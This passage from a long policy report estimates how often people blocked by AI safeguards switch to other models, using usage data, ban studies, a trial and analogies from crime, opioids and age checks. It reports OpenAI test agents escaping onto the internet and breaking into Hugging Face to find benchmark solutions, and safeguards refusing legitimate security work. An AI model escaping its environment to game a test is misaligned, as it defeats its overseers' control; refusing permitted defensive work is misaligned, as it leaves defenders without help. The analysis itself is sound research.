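| 23–29, offline | 17.6% | 6.7% | 29.4% |

The two zeros are wrong. The post's own daily figures show an older model, GLM-5.1, processing about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the traffic. GLM's share still more than tripled, but the daily figures suggest that the launch of a much better model, GLM-5.2, triggered the rise. Z.AI announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order. On Monday 15 June, the first working day after the withdrawal, GLM-5.1 processed only 50 billion tokens, fewer than usual. Its traffic jumped to 231 billion on the day of the announcement. If developers who had lost Fable 5 were switching to GLM in large numbers,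 some of the rise should have come before then.

The size of the shift from Anthropic also depends on the counterfactual. Between the second and fourth weeks, Anthropic's weekly volume fell by 0.32 trillion tokens while GLM's rose by about 1.8 trillion. Even if all the tokens Anthropic lost went to GLM, they would explain less than a fifth of GLM's gain. But total traffic was growing, and if Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share, it would have processed about a trillion more tokens in the fourth week than it did. That shortfall could account for more than half of GLM's gain. Compared with the week before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's volume in the fourth week was about a trillion tokens higher, so by that measure it lost nothing.

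Data from a second router, run by the US cloud company Vercel, give a different impression. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that Fable 5 reached 22 requests for every 100 sent to Claude Opus 4.8 in its four days on the gateway, so there was demand to displace. Yet Anthropic's share of spending fell only from 65% in May to 61% in June, about the same as in April, and the four largest US developers still took 95%. GLM-5.2's daily volume grew about 50-fold between 16 June and the end of the month, but its number of customers grew much faster, so many teams may have been trying it out without moving their main work.

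Vercel does not report where the Fable 5 requests went. Many may have gone back to Opus 4.8, which these teams could easily use instead. Anthropic's total would then hardly change, so company-level shares can't show this kind of substitution.

### Why a fall from 55% to 33% is not a substitution rate

In an article on how the US restrictions had increased interest in open models, the newspaper Dawn reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of usage on OpenRouter fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. This 40% relative drop in usage share on one platform does not show that the restrictions drove away 40% of these companies' users.

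Almost all of the fall came before the order. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), a snapshot from 14 April, puts the three companies' shares over the preceding four weeks at 13.3%, 12.3% and 9.8%, or 35.4% in total. The sources may count usage slightly differently, but on these figures about nine-tenths of the decline had happened two months before the government acted. The combined share was already down to 33.0% in the first week of June, before anyone had used Fable 5. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models had exceeded 30% of OpenRouter's traffic every week since 8 February. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* reports that they took a lasting lead over US models around 19 March.

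The shift toward open-weight models continued after the restriction ended. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models processed 29% of tokens in June and 56% in August, when Fable 5 had been back for a month, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

Price better explains most of this shift. An OpenRouter employee said Chinese open models were priced 60% to 90% below US ones, The Decoder reports, and the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save money. Codesota also attributes the shift to price. It estimates that Anthropic had 12.3% of the tokens in the spring but 46.3% of the spending, so the work that moved was mostly work that buyers wanted done cheaply.

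A company can also lose share without losing any users. If three companies process 55 of 100 units in January and 66 of 200 in June, their share falls from 55% to 33% even though their volume rises by a fifth. Volume on OpenRouter grew much faster than in this example. Journal du Net found that monthly volume rose about 18-fold in 11 months. Codesota calculated that Anthropic's volume grew 5.5-fold over the year to April while its share halved.

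Token counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 uses 16,000, so a developer who moved the same work from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would add more than two and a half times as many tokens to GLM's total as GPT-5.5 lost. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) warns that its token counts do not measure users, requests or spending, and that they exclude usage on developers' own services and requests that customers keep private.

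Most importantly, s describes the behaviour of criminals, and these users are legitimate customers. A software company that uses a router can change models by editing a line of code, and many had prepared to do so. Oren Michels, who runs the company Barndoor AI, told Dawn that nobody now buys from only one AI supplier. Criminals may take longer to switch because they need a model that will comply and an account that won't expose them, but some want the capability more than ordinary customers do and will keep looking. Even a perfect measurement of legitimate users' switching could therefore overstate or understate s.

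### What 832 banned accounts can show

Developers' reports on misuse cover the relevant people but usually don't follow them after the company bans them. The largest published set comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched 13,873 observed actions to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of tactics and gave each account a risk score.

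Most of the activity was preparation. In 69% of the accounts, people used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), so sorting actors by skill alone would miss much of the variation in risk.

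The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated operations easier, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. Substitution could also produce this pattern, and the published figures don't rule it out. Suppose that 134 of 400 misusers (33.5%) are medium risk or higher. If 160 of the low-risk ones moved to a more permissive model and nobody else changed, the share on Claude would rise to 56% without any increase in the number of dangerous people.

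Guru and colleagues also chose the 832 accounts because they had enough detail to classify, which probably favours people who used Claude heavily or did little to hide their purpose. They treat each account as one actor, although one person can hold many accounts.

The analysis doesn't cover what people did after Anthropic banned them, so it provides no estimate of s in the equation. It also gives only a rough idea of how much harm was at stake. Impact accounts for at most 30 of the risk score's 100 points and combines actual with potential consequences. A person who wrote ransomware and never used it could score as high as one who extorted a hospital, and an average score cannot be converted into expected losses.

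Case reports sometimes follow a group after its ban, but the groups they describe are unusual. Anthropic warned that the cases in its September 2026 threat report, which covers seven kinds of harm from fraud to biological misuse, "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, as quoted by CyberScoop. Case reports also tend to miss people who gave up, so a substitution rate calculated from them would probably be too high.

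### RAND's trial and the missing data on threat actors

Even a good overall rate would not be enough, because the equation requires s for each type of actor. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, identifies a significant gap in knowledge about how AI-enabled cyber risk is spread across threat actors, particularly below expert level. The study, which AISI commissioned, tests how much AI helps people of different skill levels, but does not measure how many real attackers belong to each type.

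The study ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of its 157 participants had AI for a set of hacking challenges. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

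Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those, or a fifth of the AI group, kept going even though they needed at least three follow-up requests. They had an assigned task and no fear of arrest, so novices planning a real attack might give up sooner. AI also helped novices most with the first questions of each attack, and Aguirre and colleagues think that it gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue. If so, a refusal at the start might end an attempt when the same refusal a week later would not, but the trial didn't test this.

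Newer models have made the trial's findings on ability out of date. In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, a coding agent, solved all the trial's challenges in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and its operators gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking. Kimi K3 has since done better than Opus 4.6 on AISI's simulated network, so an open-weight model can probably provide comparable help. A novice attempting something as hard as these challenges therefore has an alternative with a high harm ratio, and the restriction's effect depends mainly on whether the novice finds that alternative and manages to set it up.

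### Staggered restrictions

A usable estimate of s needs people whose harmful attempts a restriction has stopped, a way to observe their later attempts elsewhere, and a similar group that the restriction did not affect. The comparison group is needed because users also switch models when nothing has been restricted. In August 2026, with no ban in force, nine in ten of the teams on Vercel's gateway that had used Fable 5 cut back, TechCentral.ie reports. The most common replacement was Claude Opus 5, which cost about half as much. If the government had suspended Fable 5 that month, a before-and-after comparison would have counted all of this ordinary switching as substitution caused by the suspension.

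A developer could create the comparison by introducing a safeguard at different times for similar sets of accounts. The rate would then be

s = (rise in attempts elsewhere in the restricted group − rise in the comparison group) / attempts blocked

Suppose two groups each make 1,000 harmful attempts a month on the restricted model and 100 on others. A safeguard applied only to the first group stops 800 of its attempts, and its attempts on other models rise to 600. In the same month, the comparison group's attempts on other models rise to 200 because a cheap new model has come out. The share of stopped attempts that moved to other models is (500 − 100)/800, or 50%. Ignoring the comparison group would give 500/800, or 62.5%.

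The developer would have to assign linked accounts to the same group, since an operator with nine accounts could otherwise keep using the unrestricted ones. The larger difficulty is ethical, because few people would accept leaving a safeguard against pathogen design off for half of users for an experiment. Developers could more easily justify briefly delaying safeguards against spam or minor fraud, but the result might not apply to the rare and severe attacks for which s matters most.

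After the June withdrawal, Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services before the cloud platforms, so for a short time some customers had it back and similar ones did not. A routing service could identify the teams that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June, record which models they used while it was offline, and check whether they left those models when it returned. Vercel publishes only anonymous totals, but its August analysis shows that it can follow the same teams over time. The new usage limits and the stricter classifier would complicate the comparison, and so would the government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners during the same weeks (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The result would mostly describe honest developers, including security researchers who had lost a tool, but researchers in other fields have used similar staggered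 changes to measure substitution among people who were breaking the law.

Anthropic can estimate part of s from its own data. When Fable 5 blocks a request and passes it to Opus 4.8, Anthropic can see whether the user accepts the weaker answer, rephrases the request or stops. Breaking these outcomes down by seriousness would show how much blocked demand stays with Anthropic, although a user who stops may have gone to a competitor.

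### Following banned groups across providers

To trace the rest of the demand, companies would have to share information. After banning a group, a developer could ask other providers whether they recognise the same malware, payment details or network addresses. If it bans 100 groups and the other providers find 30 of them, the substitution rate is at least 30%. If tests with imitation accounts show that those providers detect only half of such groups, the best estimate rises to 60%. The rate could be higher, because some of the remaining groups may be running open-weight models on their own computers, where no provider can see them. If police records show that 20 groups have broken up, the rate can't exceed 80%, which leaves a range of 60% to 80%.

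Even this range assumes that groups are equally easy to detect, but skilled groups change their accounts, payment methods and tools, so partners will tend to miss the people who could do the most harm. That would make both the reported rate for skilled actors and an average weighted by harm too low. Researchers can detect the use of local models from logs on attackers' own computers, like those Cisco Talos collected, but only when attackers are careless enough to expose those logs.

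Sharing data on bans could also harm people who did nothing wrong, because developers sometimes ban the wrong people and a shared list could spread those mistakes to every major provider. Companies could reduce this risk by using the list only for research, never to refuse service. They could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. It works well for exact matches, such as a payment card, but poorly for a group that has changed its details and can be recognised only by its style of work. To judge that style, an investigator has to read private conversations.

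Companies may also not keep records long enough to see where blocked users go. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate attempts to get around its safeguards, and acknowledged that the policy had drawbacks for its customer relationships. A blocked person might take months to find an alternative, so tracking them would require companies to keep records for longer, at least on people they have banned.

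Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI to malicious cyber activity. If it recorded each attack's victims and losses, along with the models the attackers used or tried to use, analysts could weight s by harm instead of by number of accounts. Some of this information already exists, because developers share intelligence on particular groups with the authorities and with one another. But a database of attacks would omit everyone who gave up after a refusal, so the substitution rate would appear to be close to 100%. Analysts would have to get the denominator from the developers' own lists of blocked users.

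## Lost defensive use and lost monitoring

The equation subtracts lost defensive use and lost monitoring from a restriction's gain, but no source has measured either loss. The evidence consists of case reports, which show how each loss happens but not how often, because companies and journalists choose cases that stand out.

### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents a benchmark of hacking tasks but no direct internet access. They got online through an unknown flaw in another company's software and, according to Hugging Face's reconstruction, searched its servers for the benchmark's solutions. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between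 9 and 13 July.

Hugging Face first gave the log of the intruder's actions to leading closed models to find out what it had done. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes this to safeguards that cannot distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped the company decode most of the commands that the agents had encrypted and finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

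The refusals probably did little harm in this case. Hugging Face does not report that the agents got any further because of them, and the switch kept the stolen credentials in the log on the company's systems. A slow alarm may have caused a longer delay than the refusals did. The agents spread through several internal clusters over a weekend, and one of the company's fixes was an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

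Hugging Face adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before they need it.

### The "safety penalty"

A month later, *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco Talos, used the case to make a general argument. The penalty is the time defenders lose when safeguards meant for the general public block legitimate security work, such as decoding malware or explaining how an exploit works. After each refusal, an analyst has to do the job by hand, which helps the attacker during a live attack. Bianco argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse or remove the refusals from one that does. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models whose safety constraints have been removed.

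Bianco writes that moving to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face reports no such delay. OpenAI had also turned off the safeguards for its test, so the intruder had not changed models to avoid a refusal.

Bianco also observes that closed models used to be far enough ahead of open-weight models to be worth using despite their refusals, but that most of that lead has since disappeared. If so, a defender who can switch to an open-weight model now loses less from refusals than before. The argument about lost defensive use is strongest for defenders who can't switch. Hugging Face's business is working with open-weight models, and Bianco points out that most organisations lack that expertise.

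Security researchers complained about Claude Fable 5 from its launch in June. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, who found that it rejected anything loosely connected with cybersecurity, even a request to read a blog post. Anthropic had acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA, OpenAI et Anthropic font fuir les* (2026) collects similar complaints about both companies. Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, said the limits changed almost daily, even inside the programmes that loosen them, and were driving serious researchers to downloadable models such as GLM.

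Better filters may still block defensive use, because an attacker and a defender can make the same request. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told Begeek that exploiting a bug can be a key step in confirming that it is real and worth fixing.

Some researchers would use open-weight models even if leading models never refused their requests. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of CrowdFense, uses leading models to work out how software functions but prefers local ones for finding vulnerabilities, so that an undisclosed flaw can't leak through a cloud service. An analyst who assumed that all such researchers switched because of refusals would overestimate the defensive loss.

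The June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led to a wider protest. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter against it by 16 June, organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. They argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, and that other leading models shared the problem behind it (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). But if attackers could get the same help from other models, so could defenders, and neither side lost much for that kind of work. The worry about precedent is harder to answer, because companies that expect such orders may stop building tools for defenders.

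Published refusal rates don't show how much defensive work safeguards interrupt. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average covers every kind of user. If security work made up 4% of sessions and the safeguards interrupted three-quarters of it, the overall rate would be only 3%.

Researchers working on vaccines or treatments can lose access in the same way. Anthropic expected Fable 5's biology safeguards to block many legitimate requests and accepted this at launch because misuse could be catastrophic. It loosened the safeguards somewhat in August, again without giving a figure for how much protective research they had delayed.

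### Vetted access for defenders

Developers' main reply is that defenders can apply for a version with fewer restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos in June 2026 through Anthropic's invitation-only programme. In April, OpenAI had announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI opposes limiting such models to a handful of approved partners, arguing that criminals will use whatever is available in the meantime.

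Approval takes time. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gave a target of two business days for a decision. The programme has since grown to three tiers and covers more models, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October, gives a target of seven business days for a decision or a request for more information. Access to Mythos on other companies' clouds takes about five more business days. Anthropic doesn't publish actual waiting times or the share of applicants it accepts. One applicant, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), reports being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon, but that was in May, when the programme was tiny.

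These targets are too slow for anyone who applies after an attack has begun. The intrusion at Hugging Face started on a Thursday and ended the following Monday. A defender who applied on the first day could have expected an answer on that Monday under the July target, and a week after that under the October one. Approval would not have unblocked Fable anyway, because Anthropic's programme then covered only Opus and Sonnet models. The Record reports that OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own programme after the breach, giving Hugging Face access to OpenAI's models without the restrictive filters.

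Vetting also leaves some defenders with partial access or none. Individuals can apply for only one of Anthropic's three tiers. A security firm needs separate approval for each service in which its staff use the model on customers' systems. Anthropic is not yet reviewing applications for products that customers would use themselves. In July Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and warned that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked.

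### How large the defensive loss must be

Defenders who switch to another model lose only the difference between the two models, as attackers do. Let D be the harm that excluded defenders would have prevented with the restricted model. If a share s of them switch to an alternative that gives a fraction r of the protection, then

Defensive loss = D × (1 − s × r)

Here s and r describe defenders, and their values may differ from those for attackers. In Anterola and colleagues' cyber figures, vetted access averted $11.7 billion a year when every excluded attacker switched to a weaker model. If every excluded defender also switches and keeps 80% of the protection, the loss is 20% of D. That loss cancels the gain only if D reaches $58.5 billion a year, about 12% of the assumed $500 billion yearly cost of cybercrime.

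If only half of the defenders manage to switch, defenders as a group lose 60% of the protection. A D of $19.5 billion is then enough to cancel the gain. Bianco's point about unprepared organisations therefore matters more to the result than the complaints of researchers who already run GLM.

Nobody knows the value of D. Anterola and colleagues in effect set it to zero, while the signatories of Stamos's letter evidently think it is large. Giving vetted defenders access should lower D, because the defenders with the most to protect are the most likely to apply, and D counts only those who remain without access. Attackers and defenders also choose from many of the same alternatives, so a good new open-weight model tends to reduce both the restriction's benefit and the harm it does to defense.

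### What Anthropic could see

The value of monitoring is harder to estimate because it depends on what people do with the information. The most detailed example is Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure of five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published such evidence before.

The virology platform, the bird flu researcher and the grant application on viral immune evasion are three of the five cases. The other two concern researchers in state-supported programmes who worked on venoms and toxins. One built a collection of venom molecules and software to optimise them, and the stated goals included new painkillers. The other redesigned toxins and told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design, because its purpose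 is to keep novices away from known biological weapons. Monitoring picked up activity that the restriction did not cover.

Anthropic could detect and ban these accounts because its models run on its own systems. It could examine conversations, link accounts and share its findings with governments and other AI companies. It also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

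It is less clear what this information prevented. Anthropic used it to improve its safeguards and worked with partners to take down the relay networks behind the virology platform, but it does not report that any government stopped a dangerous project as a result.

Running a model in-house doesn't guarantee that the developer will notice misuse, either. According to a Reuters account that Forlini cites, OpenAI's staff began to see signs that their own agents had escaped only on the weekend after Hugging Face announced the breach.

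### Blocking an answer without losing the user

Losing oversight can make a restriction backfire even if the harm ratio is not above 1/s, provided the lost information would have helped protect people from other attackers. Suppose an unrestricted model would answer everyone. If 95% of the uplift survives a block because users move to good alternatives, the block removes 5%, and answering under close monitoring is better only if the monitoring prevents more than that. If only 30% of the uplift survives, monitoring would have to prevent more than 70%, which is far less likely.

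Pushing users away therefore does more harm than good only when they have a good alternative, the developer can recognise them, and somebody acts on the information in time. The bird flu researcher's case comes closest to meeting these conditions. The two weak models gave the researcher little help, while the researcher's messages let Anthropic see plans for work on a potential pandemic virus by a group that probably had samples. Blocking those models as well might have sent the researcher to a more capable open-weight model, and would have stopped Anthropic from seeing the work.

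Monitoring would have achieved less in the case of the immune-evasion grant. Opus 5 drafted it for one of a reseller's many customers, and did so quickly that an investigator would have had almost no chance to identify the customer before it finished.

A developer can usually block a request and still monitor the user, because a refusal withholds the answer but leaves the account open. The blocked attempt can also be a warning. In the virology case, a block started the investigation that uncovered the platform. When the operator came back after the ban, the platform's developers still used Claude to write code. Anthropic could therefore see them building the system that sent biology prompts to other models, though it could not see those prompts.

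Withdrawing a model completely ends this kind of evidence, because nobody can send it suspicious requests. The June order ended only some of it, because Anthropic's other models stayed online and Anthropic could still see the users who switched to them. Blocking by location can also weaken monitoring, even when no users leave. The virology platform disguised its traffic as American and used a service that retained no data, so Anthropic saw less of the platform's users than it would have seen of customers who didn't hide their location.

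Vetted access can increase monitoring. Anthropic requires most participants in its programme for cyber defenders to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. A defender whose requests are blocked less often may therefore be monitored more closely than an ordinary user.

People who run models on their own hardware sometimes remain partly visible to AI developers because they also use hosted models. A consultant probably working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a platform for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, although the platform ran on local models. Anthropic found the project because the consultant relied on Claude for the engineering. Its ban stopped that help but had no effect on the finished platform. As local models become good enough to do the engineering too, developers will detect fewer such projects.

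## Measured substitution after restrictions in other fields

No study has yet followed people blocked by an AI model to an alternative and counted the harm they did with it. Criminologists and economists have measured this kind of substitution after restrictions on other things, including burglary, prescription drugs and websites. Some of those restrictions produced a clear net benefit and at least one produced no detectable net benefit, so the studies don't provide a default substitution rate, but they do show how to estimate the rate and what makes it high or low.

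### Crime around a protected area

If a city installs better locks and lighting on one housing estate, burglars may go to the next estate instead. Criminologists call this displacement. Crime can also fall in nearby streets that got no new protection, perhaps because offenders don't know where the protection ends. This is called diffusion of benefits.

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, proposed a measure that covers both, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It uses crime counts from before and after the change in a treated area A, a surrounding buffer zone B and a control area C that the scheme should not affect:

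WDQ = (B after / C after − B before / C before) / (A after / C after − A before / C before)

The bottom of the fraction is the treated area's improvement relative to the control area, and the top is the change in the buffer zone relative to the same control. Dividing by the control area's count removes trends that affect the whole city. In an invented example, burglary is already falling everywhere:

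| | Burglaries before | Burglaries after | Ratio to control before | Ratio to control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated area | 200 | 120 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| Buffer zone | 150 | 165 | 0.150 | 0.183 |
| Control area | 1,000 | 900 | | |

The treated area's ratio falls by 0.067 and the buffer zone's rises by 0.033, so the quotient is −0.5, meaning that half of the burglaries prevented in the treated area moved to the buffer zone. The counts give the same result. If both areas had followed the control area's 10% decline, the treated area would have had 180 burglaries and the buffer zone 135. The scheme therefore prevented 60 burglaries in the treated area and added 30 in the buffer zone, for a net reduction of 30. An analyst without a control area would see 80 fewer burglaries in the treated area and 15 more in the buffer zone, and would conclude that only 19% had moved.

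At a quotient of −1, displacement cancels the whole gain, and below −1, total crime rises. A positive quotient indicates diffusion. If burglaries in the buffer zone had dropped to 120, the quotient would have been 0.25 and the scheme would have prevented 75 burglaries instead of 60. The equation for AI restrictions has no term for diffusion, although it could occur if a person refused by one model wrongly assumed that every model would refuse.

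If a displaced burglary does as much harm as a prevented one, the harm ratio r is one and the substitution rate s is the negative of the quotient. However, the quotient leaves out burglars who travel beyond the buffer zone and, if it is calculated only from burglaries, those who switch to robbery.

In 2009, Guerette and Bowers reviewed more than 200 evaluations of schemes like this. Of these, 102 contained some information about displacement or diffusion, and they provided 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. When crime moved, the amount displaced was on average smaller than the reduction in the treated area, so most schemes seem to have reduced crime overall.

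The 26% is a share of observations, not a substitution rate, so it would be the same whether those schemes displaced a tenth of the crime they prevented or nine-tenths. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that two reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was consistent with displacement or diffusion, and it advises readers to treat the figures as a general guide. Evaluators also tend to design their studies to detect the main effect, so they can easily miss a modest amount of displacement. Even so, the review is good evidence against the common belief that offenders always go elsewhere.

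### OxyContin and heroin

Purdue Pharma introduced the slow-release painkiller OxyContin in the United States in 1996. Each pill contained enough of the opioid oxycodone for 12 hours, and people who crushed it got the full dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced the pill with one that is hard to crush. Patients who swallowed their pills whole got the same pain relief as before, so the change resembles an AI safeguard that blocks misuse without affecting legitimate use.

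Purdue made the switch nationwide within days, so researchers had no unaffected states to use as a control. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) instead compared states by their rates of OxyContin misuse before the switch, because the new pill should have had more effect where misuse was more common. Those rates ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island.

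Before 2010, states' heroin death rates were almost unrelated to their rates of OxyContin misuse. After that, heroin deaths rose more in states where initial misuse had been higher. For each additional percentage point of initial misuse, misuse fell by a further 0.8 points and heroin deaths rose by a further 2.5 per 100,000 people by 2013. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 for each point by which misuse fell. The result held when Alpert and colleagues left out Florida, which was closing clinics that sold opioids freely at about that time. OxyContin misuse predicted the rise in heroin deaths, but painkiller misuse in general did not.

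Alpert and colleagues estimate that without the new pill, heroin deaths would have risen by 21% between 2010 and 2013 instead of 101%. This estimate is less reliable than the comparison between states because it describes a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, relied more on timing. They searched 2009 to 2011 for the month when the trend in heroin deaths changed most clearly, and found that it was September 2010, one month after the new pill arrived. They also checked seven other opioids and found no significant downward break in any of them that quarter, so a general crackdown on opioids is an unlikely explanation.

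The new pill may have prevented deaths from OxyContin even if some users shifted to heroin, so the shift alone doesn't show that the pill failed. Alpert and colleagues found no statistically significant change in total overdose deaths. Evans and colleagues could not rule out that one heroin death had replaced each opioid death prevented. Both papers sometimes draw stronger conclusions than these. Alpert and colleagues, for example, conclude that substitution "completely unraveled the benefits", but their estimates for total deaths are too imprecise to exclude a modest fall or rise.

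The result also varied by state. Evans and colleagues divided the states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths were above or below the median before the change. They used heroin deaths to gauge how easy heroin was to get. In three groups, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after the change. In the group that was high on both measures, combined deaths grew slightly faster, if anything. Among states with high oxycodone shipments, the difference between those with plentiful heroin and those with little was statistically significant. The new pill may therefore have saved lives where heroin was hard to find, though this evidence weakened when Evans and colleagues added data from 2013 and 2014.

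A rough calculation shows how substitution by a minority could cancel the whole gain. Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.15% of people who take painkillers recreationally die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. If these rates represent the harm from each drug, the harm ratio r is about 3.3, and the gain disappears once the share who switch, s, reaches 1/r, or 30%. If 100,000 people stopped misusing painkillers, 150 fewer would die each year, but if 30,000 of them took up heroin, 150 would die each year from using it.

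In a survey of people in drug treatment that both papers cite, about a third of OxyContin users had replaced it with other drugs, and about 70% of those had chosen heroin. Nearly a quarter of the OxyContin users had therefore switched to heroin, which is not far below the 30% at which the gain disappears. The comparison is loose because people in treatment are not typical users, and those who crushed OxyContin probably faced a higher risk of death than the average recreational user.

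The long-run effect may be better, because a pill that is hard to abuse can stop people from starting. Evans and colleagues estimate that this might eventually prevent about 120 deaths a year. They add that the transition could take a decade or more, because fatal overdoses among people addicted to heroin happen on average five to ten years after first use.

### Age checks on pornography sites

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to verify that their visitors are adults, and 24 other states have since passed similar laws. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked all visitors from most of these states. Its two main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone.

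In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) measured how searches changed after age-verification laws, using Google Trends data on how popular a search term is in each state. They used a method called synthetic control, which compares each state that has a law with a weighted mix of states without one. Ideally, searches in the mix match those in the state until the law takes effect, so that later differences can be attributed to the law.

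Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest complying site were 51% lower than in the comparison. Searches for the largest non-complying site were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs, which can make a visitor appear to be in another state, were 23.6% higher. Lang and colleagues had registered their hypotheses and preferred method in advance, and their results were consistent across 3,200 estimates that varied the method.

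Google Trends reports searches on a relative scale, so the 48.1% rise and the 51% fall have different bases and don't show what share of users switched. If both sites started with 100 searches, the complying site lost 51 and the non-complying site gained 48, which suggests a substitution rate of up to 94%. If the non-complying site started with only 40, it gained 19 and the rate was at most 38%. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports that searches for these sites correlate strongly with visits to them. This makes searches a better indicator of behaviour, but the bases are still different. VPN use adds further error, because Google may count a user's searches in another state.

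Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided both problems by using browsing records from about 550,000 computers and mobile devices. The records show the minutes spent on each site and the device's home market, even when its owner uses a VPN. Brown and colleagues compared devices in states that Pornhub had blocked with devices in states that it had not blocked, or had not blocked yet. They estimated what happened to every 100 hours that people had been spending on the 25 largest adult sites:

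| Outcome after one to two months | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that had never restricted access | 50 |
| Stayed on restricted sites, probably through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted to unrestricted sites | 10 |
| Ended | 10 |

In the equation's terms, only 20 of these hours were blocked demand, because people with VPNs got past the restriction. Half of the 20 hours moved to another site, so s was about 50%. Counting VPN use as substitution would raise the rate to 80% and confuse two problems with different remedies. A check that doesn't depend on location could reduce VPN use, but it would do nothing about sites that ignore the law.

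Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, but total time on adult sites fell by only about a tenth. An analyst with data from Pornhub alone would have greatly overestimated the overall decline. AI developers are in a similar position when they count refusals and bans on their own services.

Neither study measured harm. If the unrestricted sites are no worse than Pornhub, the laws cut the harm that the blocked viewing would have done by at least half. Critics worry that the laws push people towards more dangerous sites. With s at 50%, this would increase the harm only if those sites were more than twice as harmful as Pornhub.

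The laws are meant to protect children, but Brown and colleagues had data only on adults. Their indirect evidence about teenagers is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. But viewing on computers fell further in households with children than in those without. The records also leave out private browsing, and 87% of the devices were computers, although most people watch pornography on their phones.

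### Why the outcomes differed

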